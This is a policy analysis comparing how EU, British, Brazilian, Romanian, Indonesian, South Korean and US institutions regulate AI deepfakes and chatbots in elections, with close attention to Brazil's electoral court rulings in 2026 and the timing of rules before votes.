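European regulators have power over the online channels that the FCC cannot reach. The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections. In March 2024 the European Commission published election guidelines that advised them to set up an internal team for each election, label deepfakes clearly and direct voters to official information.

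The guidelines are not binding, but they carry more weight than India's advisories because a binding duty backs them. A platform that departs from them has to show that its own measures are equally effective, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it breaches the duty.

The Commission supervises the largest platforms and shares the work with a coordinator in each country, usually the telecom or media regulator. Germany's coordinator is the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, electricity and railways. About three weeks before the federal election of February 2025, it ran a stress test in which platforms including TikTok, Meta and X worked through election scenarios.

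The Act can also cover some chatbots. In May 2024, three weeks before the European elections, the Commission demanded internal documents from Microsoft about whether the AI features in its Bing search engine could mislead voters, and threatened a fine if it did not supply them. Standalone chatbots fit less neatly, because the Act covers platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, so the Commission could apply the Act's strictest duties to that feature if it treated it as a search engine.

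The Commission has been quicker to open cases than to finish them. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote amid evidence of a covert campaign on TikTok, and the Commission opened a formal case against the company within two weeks. A year later it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, after a two-year case. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, and was not directly connected with an election.

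### Ofcom

Britain has avoided a dispute like the one between the FCC and the FEC because its law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. The main parties get free broadcasts, and Ofcom requires broadcasters to be impartial and to follow extra rules during campaigns. Ofcom has regulated online services only since Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. Under that Act it can fine a platform £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, far more than the planned £500,000 limit on Electoral Commission fines.

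But the Act mainly covers illegal content and the protection of children. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers dropped duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, and a deepfake of a politician is not illegal in itself. Platforms must guard against foreign interference, an offence that covers some deception on behalf of a foreign state. It is also a crime to send a message one knows to be false with the intention of causing real psychological or physical harm, but most election deepfakes aim to change votes and would not meet that test.

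Ofcom also supervises platforms' systems and does not order the removal of individual posts. If a video falsely showed a British candidate withdrawing, neither Ofcom nor the Electoral Commission could order platforms to take it down. Because ministers have rejected a ban on political deepfakes, Ofcom would often have no offence to act on unless it could link the video to a foreign state.

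## The case for courts

If a video falsely shows a British candidate withdrawing, the candidate can still go to court. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, it is illegal to knowingly publish a false report of a candidate's withdrawal in order to help a rival. The Act also forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and a court can order someone to stop repeating such a statement if there is preliminary evidence that it is false. The rule on character and conduct dates from 1895. In 2010 two judges used it to cancel the election of Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament whose leaflets had falsely accused an opponent of seeking the support of violent extremists.

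Neither rule mentions technology, so a judge would not have to work out whether AI had made a statement, the difficulty ministers cited when they refused a ban. The judge would ask whether the statement was false and what the publisher meant to achieve. In the New Hampshire robocall case, a federal court likewise applied the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to calls that used a cloned voice.

Unlike legislators, judges do not stand in the elections they rule on. They must give reasons, so a losing party can compare its treatment with its rival's. One complaint is enough to start a case, whereas the US Federal Election Commission needs four votes to open an investigation. India's Patna High Court acted against an AI-generated video of Narendra Modi's late mother about a week after it appeared.

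But an ordinary court decides only the dispute in front of it. The New Hampshire judgment binds Steve Kramer, and a consultant in another state can only guess how a different judge would rule. Courts also usually cannot consult the public or set the size of a label. Brazil's TSE does not have these limits because it also writes general rules, so most of the evidence for courts as rule-makers comes from Brazil.

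### Why Brazil gave elections to judges

Under Brazil's Old Republic, Congress made the final decision on who had won its seats. A committee of the lower house examined the winners' credentials and could refuse to seat the government's opponents, a practice Brazilians called *degola*, or beheading. Getúlio Vargas took power in the revolution of 1930, and his government's 1932 electoral code made a new branch of the judiciary responsible for registering voters, counting votes and confirming winners.

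Vargas abolished the new courts in 1937, when he made himself dictator, and they returned only in 1945. Judges had taken control of elections from legislators, but they could not defend themselves against a president who did not want elections.

Complaints about the presidential race go straight to the TSE, while regional electoral courts and local election judges hear most others. Electoral lawyer Neisser told Courthouse News that the short terms of the TSE's members make its case law fluctuate more but keep members from becoming entrenched.

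The court's membership changed in the middle of the 2026 election year. Cármen Lúcia, who had steered the court's 2024 rules on AI, was president when it approved the new ones in March. By August Kassio Nunes Marques had succeeded her and Dias Toffoli had joined the court, so the group of judges interpreting the rules differed slightly from the group that wrote them. That month the TSE (2026) also announced an advisory council on disinformation and AI, with specialists from ten fields.

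### Where the power to write rules comes from

The March resolution rests on three provisions. The Electoral Code lets the TSE issue the instructions it needs to carry out the code. Article 105 of the elections law lets it do the same for that law, up to 5 March of an election year. Article 57-J requires it to regulate internet campaigning according to the technology that exists at each election.

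Sources disagree about when Congress granted this last power. Neisser dates the TSE's broader authority over digital technology to the 2009 electoral reform. That reform added internet campaigning to the elections law, but Congress did not tell the court to keep the internet rules up to date until 2017, when it added Article 57-J. The date matters because by 2017 Congress had already narrowed the TSE's general power. The 2009 reform amended Article 105 so that the court's instructions may not limit rights or set penalties that the law does not contain.

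How far this reaches is still disputed. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, told Courthouse News that resolutions can reasonably fill in the details of existing law, but called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory" because no clear legal framework covers it. A rule on labelling advertisements is easy to defend under Article 57-J, since a campaign makes the advertisement and publishes it online. The chatbot rule is harder to defend because when a voter asks a chatbot a private question, no campaign made or paid for the answer, and it is not advertising in any ordinary sense. The ban on labelled synthetic content in the last days of a campaign also restricts speech that no statute forbids, which is hard to reconcile with Article 105.

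Penalties raise a similar difficulty. Since 2024 the TSE's rules have classed the use of a deepfake as an abuse of political power and a misuse of the media, for which existing law already lets judges remove a winner from office. The TSE created no new penalty, but it applied the heaviest existing one to new conduct, and the effect on a candidate who loses a seat is much the same.

The Supreme Court has so far sided with the TSE. In October 2022, days before a presidential runoff, it refused to suspend a TSE resolution that let the TSE's president extend a removal order to copies of the same material elsewhere. Three of the Supreme Court's eleven justices sit on the TSE at any one time, so some of the people who write the rules also sit on the court that reviews them.

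### The rules of 2024 and 2026

The TSE issued its first detailed rules on AI, Resolution 23.732, in February 2024, ahead of that year's municipal elections. It built on them with Resolution 23.755 of 2 March 2026.

| Subject | Rule since 2024 | Addition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Campaigns must label synthetic content and name the technology | Platforms that sell political promotion must give advertisers a field for declaring AI |
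| Deepfakes | A ban on using them to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown | A ban on all new synthetic content that uses candidates or public figures, from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it |
| Bots | A campaign's bot may not pretend to be the candidate or another real person | AI providers may not rank, recommend or favour candidates, even on request |
| Sexual images | No specific rule for AI providers | AI providers may not create or alter sexual or nude images of candidates |
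| Platforms | Shared liability for failing to remove certain unlawful content at once | Shared liability for copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered down, without a new order |
| Proof | The complainant must show that the content is unlawful | A judge may make the person who posted it show that it is lawful |

The court consulted widely before voting. Nunes Marques, then vice-president, led the drafting from December 2025, and the court held a public hearing on the advertising rules in February. Those rules drew 326 suggestions, according to his account, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral published with the resolution. All seven judges voted for the final text. Nunes Marques presented it as an attempt to free campaigning in the physical world, where algorithms have no influence, and to set firm limits online. The 72-hour ban was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises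 at the most critical point of the election.

In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) analysed the new rules on behalf of three Brazilian organisations: Artigo 19, which defends free expression, and the research groups Aláfia Lab and IRIS. All three had asked for rules on chatbots, and they welcomed the result. A chatbot can invent facts about a candidate, and because it answers each voter privately, journalists and rivals cannot see the mistake. A 2025 survey by Aláfia Lab found that 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information, as did 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34.

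The chatbot rule is broader than that argument needs, because it covers any favouring or disfavouring of a candidate, "direct or indirect". Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that accurately reports a candidate's criminal conviction, which could push companies to refuse ordinary factual questions. A researcher at the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade told Courthouse News that compliance might require structural changes to AI systems, because it is hard to build a separate version of a model for an election.

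Boselli and colleagues also praised the ban on sexual images, because removing such an image does not undo the humiliation. They approved of a new rule requiring platforms that remove certain political posts to explain why and allow an appeal, though they wanted it to cover much more. They worried that the compliance plans could become a formality if companies never have to publish them, and that a platform might avoid writing one by claiming not to sell political promotion. The court's July order on the plans, which also covers generative AI services, partly addresses the second worry.

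They were less happy with the 72-hour ban. It was probably a response to an AI-generated video of Mauricio Macri, Argentina's former president, that appeared hours before the 2025 Buenos Aires legislative election. In the video, the fake Macri announced that his party's candidate had withdrawn and urged people to vote for a rival. But Brazil's 2024 rules already prohibited deepfakes at any time. If a deepfake is any synthetic image or voice of a person, the new ban prohibits what was already illegal. If a deepfake must also look authentic, the new ban adds a good deal, because it prohibits even labelled cartoons of a candidate for four days. The court had not said which definition applied.

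Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, found the same fault in the older text. That text treats deepfakes and other AI-generated content differently, although generative AI can now produce what once required a doctored video, without any original footage. A campaign could therefore make a clip and not know whether it needed a label or was forbidden.

The shift in the burden of proof drew the most detailed warning. A judge may order this shift, giving reasons, when manipulation is technically hard to show and proving it would be too burdensome for the complainant. The person who posted the material must then explain how and at what stages they used AI, and show that the information is true. Boselli and colleagues pointed out that someone who trims a video on a phone keeps no record of doing so, and someone who shares a clip may know nothing about how it was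 made. Detection software is too unreliable to settle the question. A campaign could therefore attack a genuine but embarrassing recording and leave its rival with the impossible task of proving that no AI was involved. Requiring judges to give reasons offers some protection, if they take the requirement seriously when working against a deadline.

### A football match and a convention

The TSE had to interpret its own rules in two disputes before the official campaign began on 16 August 2026. In the first, Lindbergh Farias, a deputy from President Lula's Workers' Party, posted a realistic video of a football match on Instagram on 13 June. In it, Lula's team beat one that included Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and Lula's main challenger. The caption accused the Bolsonaro camp of wanting to let organised crime take over the state. The video had no visible label, and about 30,600 people had watched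 it by the time Bolsonaro's Liberal Party complained.

Justice André Mendonça ordered Farias and Instagram to remove the post within 24 hours, though Farias could still make the same attack with a label. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), he explained that satire and football metaphors would not normally justify intervention, but that these figures looked real enough to confuse people who scroll quickly past short videos. He refused the party's requests for automatic blocking of copies and for warnings to other platforms because those measures might also affect journalism and comment about the dispute.

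The full court approved the order unanimously on 14 August. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but would have gone further. In his view, fabricating a person's speech is unlawful in an election even if it deceives nobody and flatters that person, because voters should decide based on what people really said.

The second dispute was already before the court. On 25 July, at the Liberal Party's convention in São Paulo, an AI-generated avatar of Jair Bolsonaro had endorsed his son Flávio, a senator, for president. The former president was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. According to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), the avatar described itself as imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision and asked supporters to welcome Flávio "with open arms". A federation of Lula's party and two allies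 asked the court to fine Flávio and take the video down.

On 1 September the TSE voted four to three against a fine. Nunes Marques, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that the message was addressed to party members and did not explicitly ask for votes. The party had streamed the convention online, but in his view that did not automatically turn a speech to members into advertising aimed at the electorate. Mendonça, Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed. The minority thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not the message asked for votes.

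The court also voted five to two to define a deepfake as realistic synthetic content, made with AI or equivalent technology, that creates, reproduces or alters "the image, voice or speech of any living, deceased or fictional person", according to the Associated Press report *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The ban applies only to deepfakes used as electoral advertising. The definition resolves part of the ambiguity that Boselli and colleagues had complained of, because it excludes crude cartoons. It does not require proof that anyone was deceived.

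The disagreement goes back to how the 2024 text was drafted. The article opens by forbidding certain fabricated content in electoral advertising, but its paragraph on deepfakes mentions only their use to help or harm a candidate. The majority read that paragraph in light of the opening sentence. The court had done the same earlier in 2026, when its ruling on the fake endorsements in Fortaleza (in the Election Judgments collection) described the ban as applying to electoral advertising. The minority's reading fits the paragraph's words better. It would also have made the rule more predictable, since deciding whether something is a deepfake is easier than deciding whether a streamed speech is really meant for members.

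The two rulings seem inconsistent. The court treated a deputy's joke on Instagram as early campaign advertising, but not an endorsement of a presidential candidate at a streamed event. In the court's defence, the football joke attacked an opponent and went straight to the public, and Mendonça's order removed it without fining anyone. Still, the same four judges supported both outcomes, one against Lula's side and one in favour of Bolsonaro's, and opponents were bound to notice. Nunes Marques and Mendonça owe their seats on the Supreme Court to Jair Bolsonaro, but Toffoli owes his to Lula, so the vote did not follow appointments exactly. Outsiders can make this comparison because the court published its reasons. Ribeiro (2026) raises the objection in the title of *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*.

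### The rules in the October campaign

The definition came 33 days before the first round of voting on 4 October. It could decide more than 50 pending cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), including cases about invented endorsements and opinion polls that never took place. Judges and campaigns had worked for six months without knowing exactly what the court's most important prohibition covered.

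Litigation over technology in Brazil's elections has grown quickly. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) describes a study that found 403 decisions on deepfakes by the country's electoral courts since 2020, with a 356% increase in 2026. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reports that the TSE had registered 804 technology-related cases about the presidential race by 21 October, four days before the runoff between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, compared with 325 at the 2022 election and 388 in 2018. Many of these cases had little to do with AI, since the campaigns also fought over WhatsApp channels and ordinary false claims.

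A large caseload shows that parties trust the court enough to use it, or at least find it useful, but also that complaints are easy to file. When a removal order can arrive within hours, a campaign has a strong incentive to file against anything its rival posts, and judges spend the last weeks before the vote settling disputes between the two sides' lawyers.

Many people ignored the rules. The fact-checking agency Lupa examined 920 pieces of AI content from the campaign and classed 554 as deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Most posts lacked the required label. Lupa's collection is not a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all campaign material broke the rules. But there was still a lot of unlabelled material online despite a binding national rule backed by fines and removal orders.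 Most of the AI advertisements that researchers counted in the United States, where the law varies by state, were also unlabelled.

Even the quickest judges act more slowly than a video can spread. An interviewee in Correio Braziliense (2026) observed that a forgery released on the eve of a vote can reach millions of people in minutes, while a removal order and an official denial take longer. This delay is the best argument for the 72-hour ban, which spares a judge from deciding whether a particular clip is deceptive.

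The heaviest penalties take years to impose. The TSE's inspector-general had admitted 12 cases alleging abuse of political or economic power or of authority. Rulings in such cases can remove a winner from office and bar a candidate from future elections. The cases need much more evidence than a request to take down content, and lawyers close to the campaigns told Meio News that they expected judgments nearer to the 2030 election. A president who had won by such abuse might serve most of a term before being removed.

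### Courts without a rule to apply

Brazil's judges disagreed about what an existing rule meant, but Indonesia's Constitutional Court made a new rule while deciding a case. The country's 2017 election law defines campaigning partly as presenting a candidate's "self-image" to voters, and a lawyer, Gugum Ridho Putra, asked the court to rule on what that phrase allowed. The question had become topical in the 2024 presidential race, when posters across the country showed Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom activists accuse of human rights abuses, as a chubby, smiling cartoon made with AI.

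On 2 January 2025 the court held that the phrase "self-image" is constitutional only if it is read to limit the pictures candidates may use. A photograph or picture must be original and recent, and the candidate must not have manipulated it excessively with AI. This kind of ruling lets a court add words to a statute without striking it down, and the added words bind everyone, as an amendment would. The judges had taken a different approach in 2019, when they rejected a complaint that a candidate for the regional upper house had won with a heavily retouched photograph.

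The ruling shows that a court can turn one person's complaint into a national rule when legislators have not acted. But a court's rule may lack detail. The judges did not explain how much manipulation is excessive, and they attached no penalty. It is debatable whether a cartoon like Prabowo's breaks the rule, since nobody could mistake it for a photograph. The ruling came more than ten months after the election that prompted it, but Indonesians do not elect another president until 2029, so the election commission has time to work out the details if it chooses to.

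Romania's Constitutional Court went much further on less evidence. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, came first in the presidential election with about 23% of the vote after a surge on TikTok. He had declared no campaign spending. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports describing coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

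Romania had no rule on AI in campaigns for Georgescu to break. A statute lets parties and candidates request an annulment for fraud, but only within three days of the vote, and that deadline had passed. The judges acted on their own initiative, under a constitutional clause that makes the court responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. The irregularities they listed included the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, in breach of electoral law, and campaign money from undeclared sources.

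Romania is the clearest example of adaptation that supporters of courts can cite. No legislature could have passed a law in the two weeks between the first round and the runoff, and the electoral authorities had not stopped the campaign on TikTok. If the intelligence was right, waiting for a statute would have let a covertly funded candidate compete for the presidency with votes won by breaking rules that everyone else had followed.

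But the same facts are also a strong argument against leaving the job to judges. Campaigns could not have known in advance which uses of AI would lead to an annulment, because the court named the offence after the vote. The annulment also penalised voters, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Even Elena Lasconi, Georgescu's opponent in the runoff, condemned the decision as an attack on democracy. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended that courts annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules. It also said that classified intelligence alone should not be enough, because candidates cannot see or challenge it.

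Romanians voted again in May 2025. The electoral authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, a nationalist who had called the annulment a coup, won the first round with about 41%, but Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul that result as well, and the judges unanimously refused.

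## How fast each institution acts, and how close to the vote

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election 12 days after the first round, too fast for any campaign to prepare. A fair comparison of institutions should measure how long each took to make a rule and how long campaigns then had to learn it before people voted.

### Five rules and their dates

| Rule | What started the clock | First day in force | Days between | Days left before the vote |
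|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices in calls | Fake Biden calls, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 | 271, to the general election |
| FEC guidance on deepfakes | Second petition, 13 July 2023 | None; non-binding guidance on 19 September 2024 | 434 | 47 |
| TSE resolution on AI | Draft, 19 January 2026 | Approved 2 March 2026 | 42 | 216 |
| TSE ruling defining a deepfake | Bolsonaro avatar, 25 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 38 | 33 |
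| South Korea's statute | AI avatar of a presidential candidate, early 2022 | 29 January 2024 | About two years | 72 |

The FCC looks fastest partly because its work began before Steve Kramer's robocalls. Akin's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the inquiry to 15 November 2023, 85 days before the ruling took effect. Comments were due by 16 January, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, so the commission had its evidence five days before the calls. The chairwoman proposed the ruling about a week after the calls. Because the FCC was only interpreting a 1991 law, the ruling could take effect the day the agency announced it.

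The 42-day figure for Brazil's resolution also makes the TSE look faster than it was. The count starts with the publication of a draft that largely kept the 2024 framework, according to The Brazilian Report's *Draft electoral rules suggest a laissez-faire approach to the 2026 vote*. If the ban on new synthetic content in the last 72 hours before the vote was a response to the fake Macri video of May 2025, the TSE took about nine and a half months to adopt it.

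The table counts the FEC's time from the second petition. Public Citizen filed its first petition in May 2023, about 16 months before the FEC reached a decision that created no enforceable rule.

South Korea's Assembly acted two years after Yoon Suk-yeol's presidential campaign showed voters an AI version of him. Most of that time passed before the parties agreed on what to do, and the statute took effect 40 days after the Assembly passed it. Singapore's Parliament passed its 2024 ban 36 days after the government introduced the bill, which was quicker than Brazil's court by a similar measure. Legislatures seem to be slow mainly at reaching agreement, and Singapore's governing party doesn't need any other party's votes. The US Congress does need agreement between parties, and it has passed no law on AI in elections since the first deepfake bills of 2023.

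Five cases are too few to rank four institutions, especially because the table lists mostly institutions that acted. A full list would include many regulators and courts that never did.

### Changing a rule

An institution that can make a rule quickly may be unable to change it quickly. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved its first detailed AI rules on 27 February 2024, as MundoCoop reported, and its next ones two years later, because it revises its instructions before each election. A 2016 resolution also limits the grounds on which it may amend them. India's Election Commission could replace its advisories more often because they are not binding.

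South Korea's Assembly wrote the 90-day period into the statute, so only the Assembly can shorten or lengthen it. A simple majority of the FCC's commissioners can reverse the agency's reading of the 1991 law, so the AI voice ruling is easy to update or overturn.

In practice, the TSE changed its rules twice after its deadline, without amending the resolution. In July it issued an order on compliance plans, telling platforms how to carry out their duties. Rechmann and Ramalho (2026) warned in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos* that companies might delete lawful posts to show that they were effective. The judges then reinterpreted the ban on deepfakes. On 25 August, 40 days before the vote, Justice André Mendonça proposed that a deepfake must be lifelike enough to pass for an authentic record (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what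 a deepfake actually is*).

The court adopted that test a week later. On the day of the ruling, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a court moving to expand its AI rules, but by that night the court had narrowed the most important one. Campaigns also learned that an endorsement at a streamed convention could count as advertising, depending on its content, language, audience and context, as Meio News reported in *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). A campaign lawyer would have struggled to apply these factors in the month that remained.

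### Enforcing a rule against one item

Brazil's electoral courts can act very quickly. Electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser estimates an hour or two for a removal, which may be right for simple cases. The 24 hours usually given in the courts' orders is the time a platform has to comply, and does not include the time before the judge ruled.

The whole process can take much longer. In the dispute over Lindbergh Farias's football video, the full court confirmed the removal order 62 days after the post appeared. For copies on other people's accounts, the TSE required the complainant to come back with specific addresses or evidence of coordination.

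Platforms do not always meet short deadlines. On 23 October 2026, two days before the presidential runoff, the court gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they were distributing political material, after Lula's campaign complained of unequal treatment. According to Agência Brasil's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material político* (2026), a justice also ordered a human review of a video Instagram had removed.

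In a related case, Meta had until the end of the runoff to carry out 17 orders or pay a daily fine. In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze found after the vote that the company had complied only partly and late. A fine can punish that, but it cannot give Lula's campaign the equal treatment it had asked for before the vote. The case also shows a drawback of the court's fast summary procedure, which does not allow expert examination. Complainants must have proof when they file, which is hard when the dispute is about how a company's algorithm distributes posts.

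Appeals take longest. The TSE issued its final ruling on the fake endorsements in Fortaleza's 2024 mayoral race on 8 May 2026, about 18 months after the vote. Specialists who reviewed the 2026 election for *Eleições expõem limites da regulação do TSE sobre big techs, dizem especialistas* (Couto, 2026) pointed to weak enforcement and conflicting decisions.

Elsewhere, even the first step is slow. South Korea's election commission took more than 15 months to file its first complaint under the ban. The FCC took 16 days to order Lingo Telecom to stop carrying illegal calls and eight months to fine Kramer, whose calls had reached thousands of homes in about an hour.

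### Why a late rule can be worse than none

Acting quickly helps only if the rule arrives well before the vote. Campaigns plan their advertising months ahead, so a late change may force a party that obeyed the old rule to throw material away while its rival loses nothing. Those who write a rule late are also more likely to know whom it will hurt, which makes it harder to agree on an impartial one.

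The Venice Commission's 2002 code of good practice, the best-known guideline on timing, says that states should not amend the fundamental elements of electoral law less than a year before an election, unless they write those elements into the constitution or another law above ordinary statutes. These elements include the electoral system, the membership of electoral commissions and constituency boundaries.

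In 2005 the Venice Commission limited the principle of stable electoral law to fundamental rules in ordinary law. Its *Revised Interpretative Declaration on the Stability of Electoral Law* (2024) extends the principle to secondary legislation, including rules made by electoral bodies. An electoral court's resolution can therefore breach the principle, as a statute can. The declaration also advises against any amendment once elections have been called, except to comply with a binding decision of a constitutional or equivalent supreme court or an international court.

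The guideline is advisory and has exceptions. Governments should not use it to keep a rule that violates international standards, or to block a reform that both government and opposition support after broad public consultation. When Georgia changed its electoral law less than a year before its October 2024 election, the Venice Commission objected that an exception would have required the government to follow the Commission's key recommendations and win broader support.

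Brazil's constitution sets a binding limit on late changes to election law. Under Article 16, a law that alters the electoral process takes effect at once but cannot apply to any election held within a year. In 2010, about four months before a general election, Congress passed a law barring candidates with certain convictions. The Supreme Court later ruled, six to five, that the law could not apply to that election.

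The TSE has a shorter deadline. Its 2026 calendar lists 5 March as the last day to publish instructions for the October vote, and under the elections law a later resolution cannot apply until the next election. In a vote on its polling rules, the TSE noted that the same article of that law requires a public hearing first. The court approved its AI rules three days before the deadline.

The two deadlines let the TSE make rules closer to the vote than Congress can. From October 2025 to 5 March 2026, Congress could no longer alter the electoral process for the coming vote, but the TSE could still write instructions for it, because legally these instructions only carry out existing statutes. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that when the TSE changes its settled case law during an election, the new reading applies only from the next one. That limit does not cover the September ruling on deepfakes,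 because the TSE had no settled definition of a deepfake to change.

### The Purcell principle

Under a similar rule, known as the "Purcell principle", American federal courts should not ordinarily change election rules close to a vote. The name comes from *Purcell v. Gonzalez*, decided on 20 October 2006, 18 days before the midterms, in which the US Supreme Court let Arizona use its new voter identification rules. The Court reasoned that late court orders can confuse voters and keep them away from the polls.

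The Supreme Court has never said how close to an election is too late for a federal court to change the rules. In February 2022 it paused an order to redraw Alabama's congressional districts about seven weeks before absentee voting began in the primary. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a late order might still be proper if, among other conditions, the case was clear-cut and the state could make the change without significant cost, confusion or hardship.

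The *Purcell* principle restrains judges but not legislators. In California, a law against deceptive election deepfakes took effect on 17 September 2024, 49 days before the presidential election, and a federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later. A strict reading of *Purcell* would have kept the law in force through the election, even if it was unconstitutional. Legislators could then pass a constitutionally doubtful ban every September and keep it in force until November. But the reasoning behind *Purcell* is weak in such a case, because voters and poll workers have nothing new to learn when a judge lifts a restriction on advertisements.

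### Are AI rules fundamental?

The Venice Commission's 2024 list of fundamental rules covers the right to vote and stand for election, boundaries and seats, the electoral system, essential elements of voting, the independence of election bodies, effective dispute resolution and contestants' access to public media. The list does not include labels on campaign videos. The closest item is access to public media, but it concerns airtime, which a labelling rule does not take away.

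In May 2006, less than five months before a general election, Brazil's Congress banned free concerts at rallies and campaign gifts such as T-shirts. The Supreme Court allowed those rules to apply that October and struck down only a ban on publishing late opinion polls. Under that precedent, Congress could probably have passed an AI labelling law in mid-2026, after the TSE's own deadline for issuing rules.

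There is a stronger case for treating a rule on AI as fundamental when breaking it can cost a winner the seat, as it can in Brazil. In its rules on electoral offences, the TSE (2026) extended that risk from deepfakes to any synthetic content that breaks election rules, so the rules on AI affect the right to stand. The shift in the burden of proof is also close to the list of fundamental rules, since it changes how judges resolve disputes. On this reading, the TSE adopted fundamental rules 216 days before a vote, short of the year recommended in the guideline. The court can point to the hearing it held and the hundreds of suggestions it received, but the exception also depends on agreement between government and opposition, which seven judges cannot provide.

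South Korea's ban on election deepfakes covers the 90 days before an election, but it first took effect 18 days into that period. The minimum fine for breaking it is 10 million won, and a winner fined 1 million won or more for an election crime loses the seat. In the ban's favour, the governing party and the opposition had agreed on it, though a deal in a subcommittee is not a broad public consultation.

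Even a minor rule can fall under the guideline if its timing harms legal certainty for voters, candidates or administrators. The TSE's definition of a deepfake, issued 33 days before the vote, probably falls under it. The judges were only explaining an existing text, and leaving it unexplained would have been worse, but the court had known since March that the text was ambiguous.

### Whether speed depends on an old statute

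Courts and agencies may look fast only because a legislature did the slow work of passing a law years before. The FCC's record supports this. It sent its warning to Lingo two days before the AI voice ruling took effect, because existing robocall law was enough. It never finished its attempt to require labels on broadcast advertisements, which had no clear statute behind it.

An old statute is not enough to make an agency act quickly. The FEC had one and still took 434 days to confirm that it covered AI. Cooksey (2024) argued that unclear legal authority, limited technical expertise, the small amount of AI in federal campaigns and constitutional concerns were each sufficient reason to make no rule. A clearer statute would have removed only the first reason, so an agency also needs a majority that wants to act.

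No Brazilian statute mentions chatbots, but the TSE, the country's electoral court, regulated them under Article 57-J of the elections law, much as the FCC relied on the 1991 law. Because Article 57-J names no particular device, it can be applied to more technologies, but it also leaves more room to argue that the court has exceeded its authority.

Romania's court is the exception, since it acted within two weeks and relied only on a general constitutional duty. Indonesia's Constitutional Court was far slower, but its ruling on AI-altered portraits gives candidates about four years' notice before the next presidential election, while the Romanian ruling gave candidates no notice.

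## Whether the rule-maker understands AI systems and can make them comply

The TSE's ban on chatbots recommending candidates came into force seven months before Brazil voted, which should have given companies time to adapt. Weeks later, in April 2026, journalists from the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three ranked them, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT listed Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais, and Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, as the "technically" best options, although Freitas had already ruled out a presidential bid. President Lula ranked between second and fifth on the lists, and Flávio Bolsonaro came last or did not appear.

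OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google replied that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views, but that is no defence under a rule that applies even when the user asks. A court can write such a rule in one sentence, but making a chatbot comply with it takes several engineering decisions. A rule-maker that does not know about those decisions leaves them to the company.

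### From a ban to a chatbot's answer

By May 2026, no settled case law had narrowed what counts as a recommendation under the TSE's rule. So when the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro tested seven chatbots that month, it treated every ranking as a breach, whatever the criterion. On that reading, a chatbot that lists candidates by poll rating breaks the rule, though newspapers regularly print such lists.

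AFP found a harder case on X, where a user gave Grok six criteria and asked which candidate to vote for. Voting-advice websites match voters to parties in much the same way, and the method sounds neutral. The Dutch data protection authority tested whether it stays neutral when a chatbot does the matching. Shortly before the October 2025 general election, it gave voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and asked for voting advice. In 56% of cases the top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, and for one chatbot the figure was more than 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. This is a better test than counting rankings because the testers knew which party fitted each profile.

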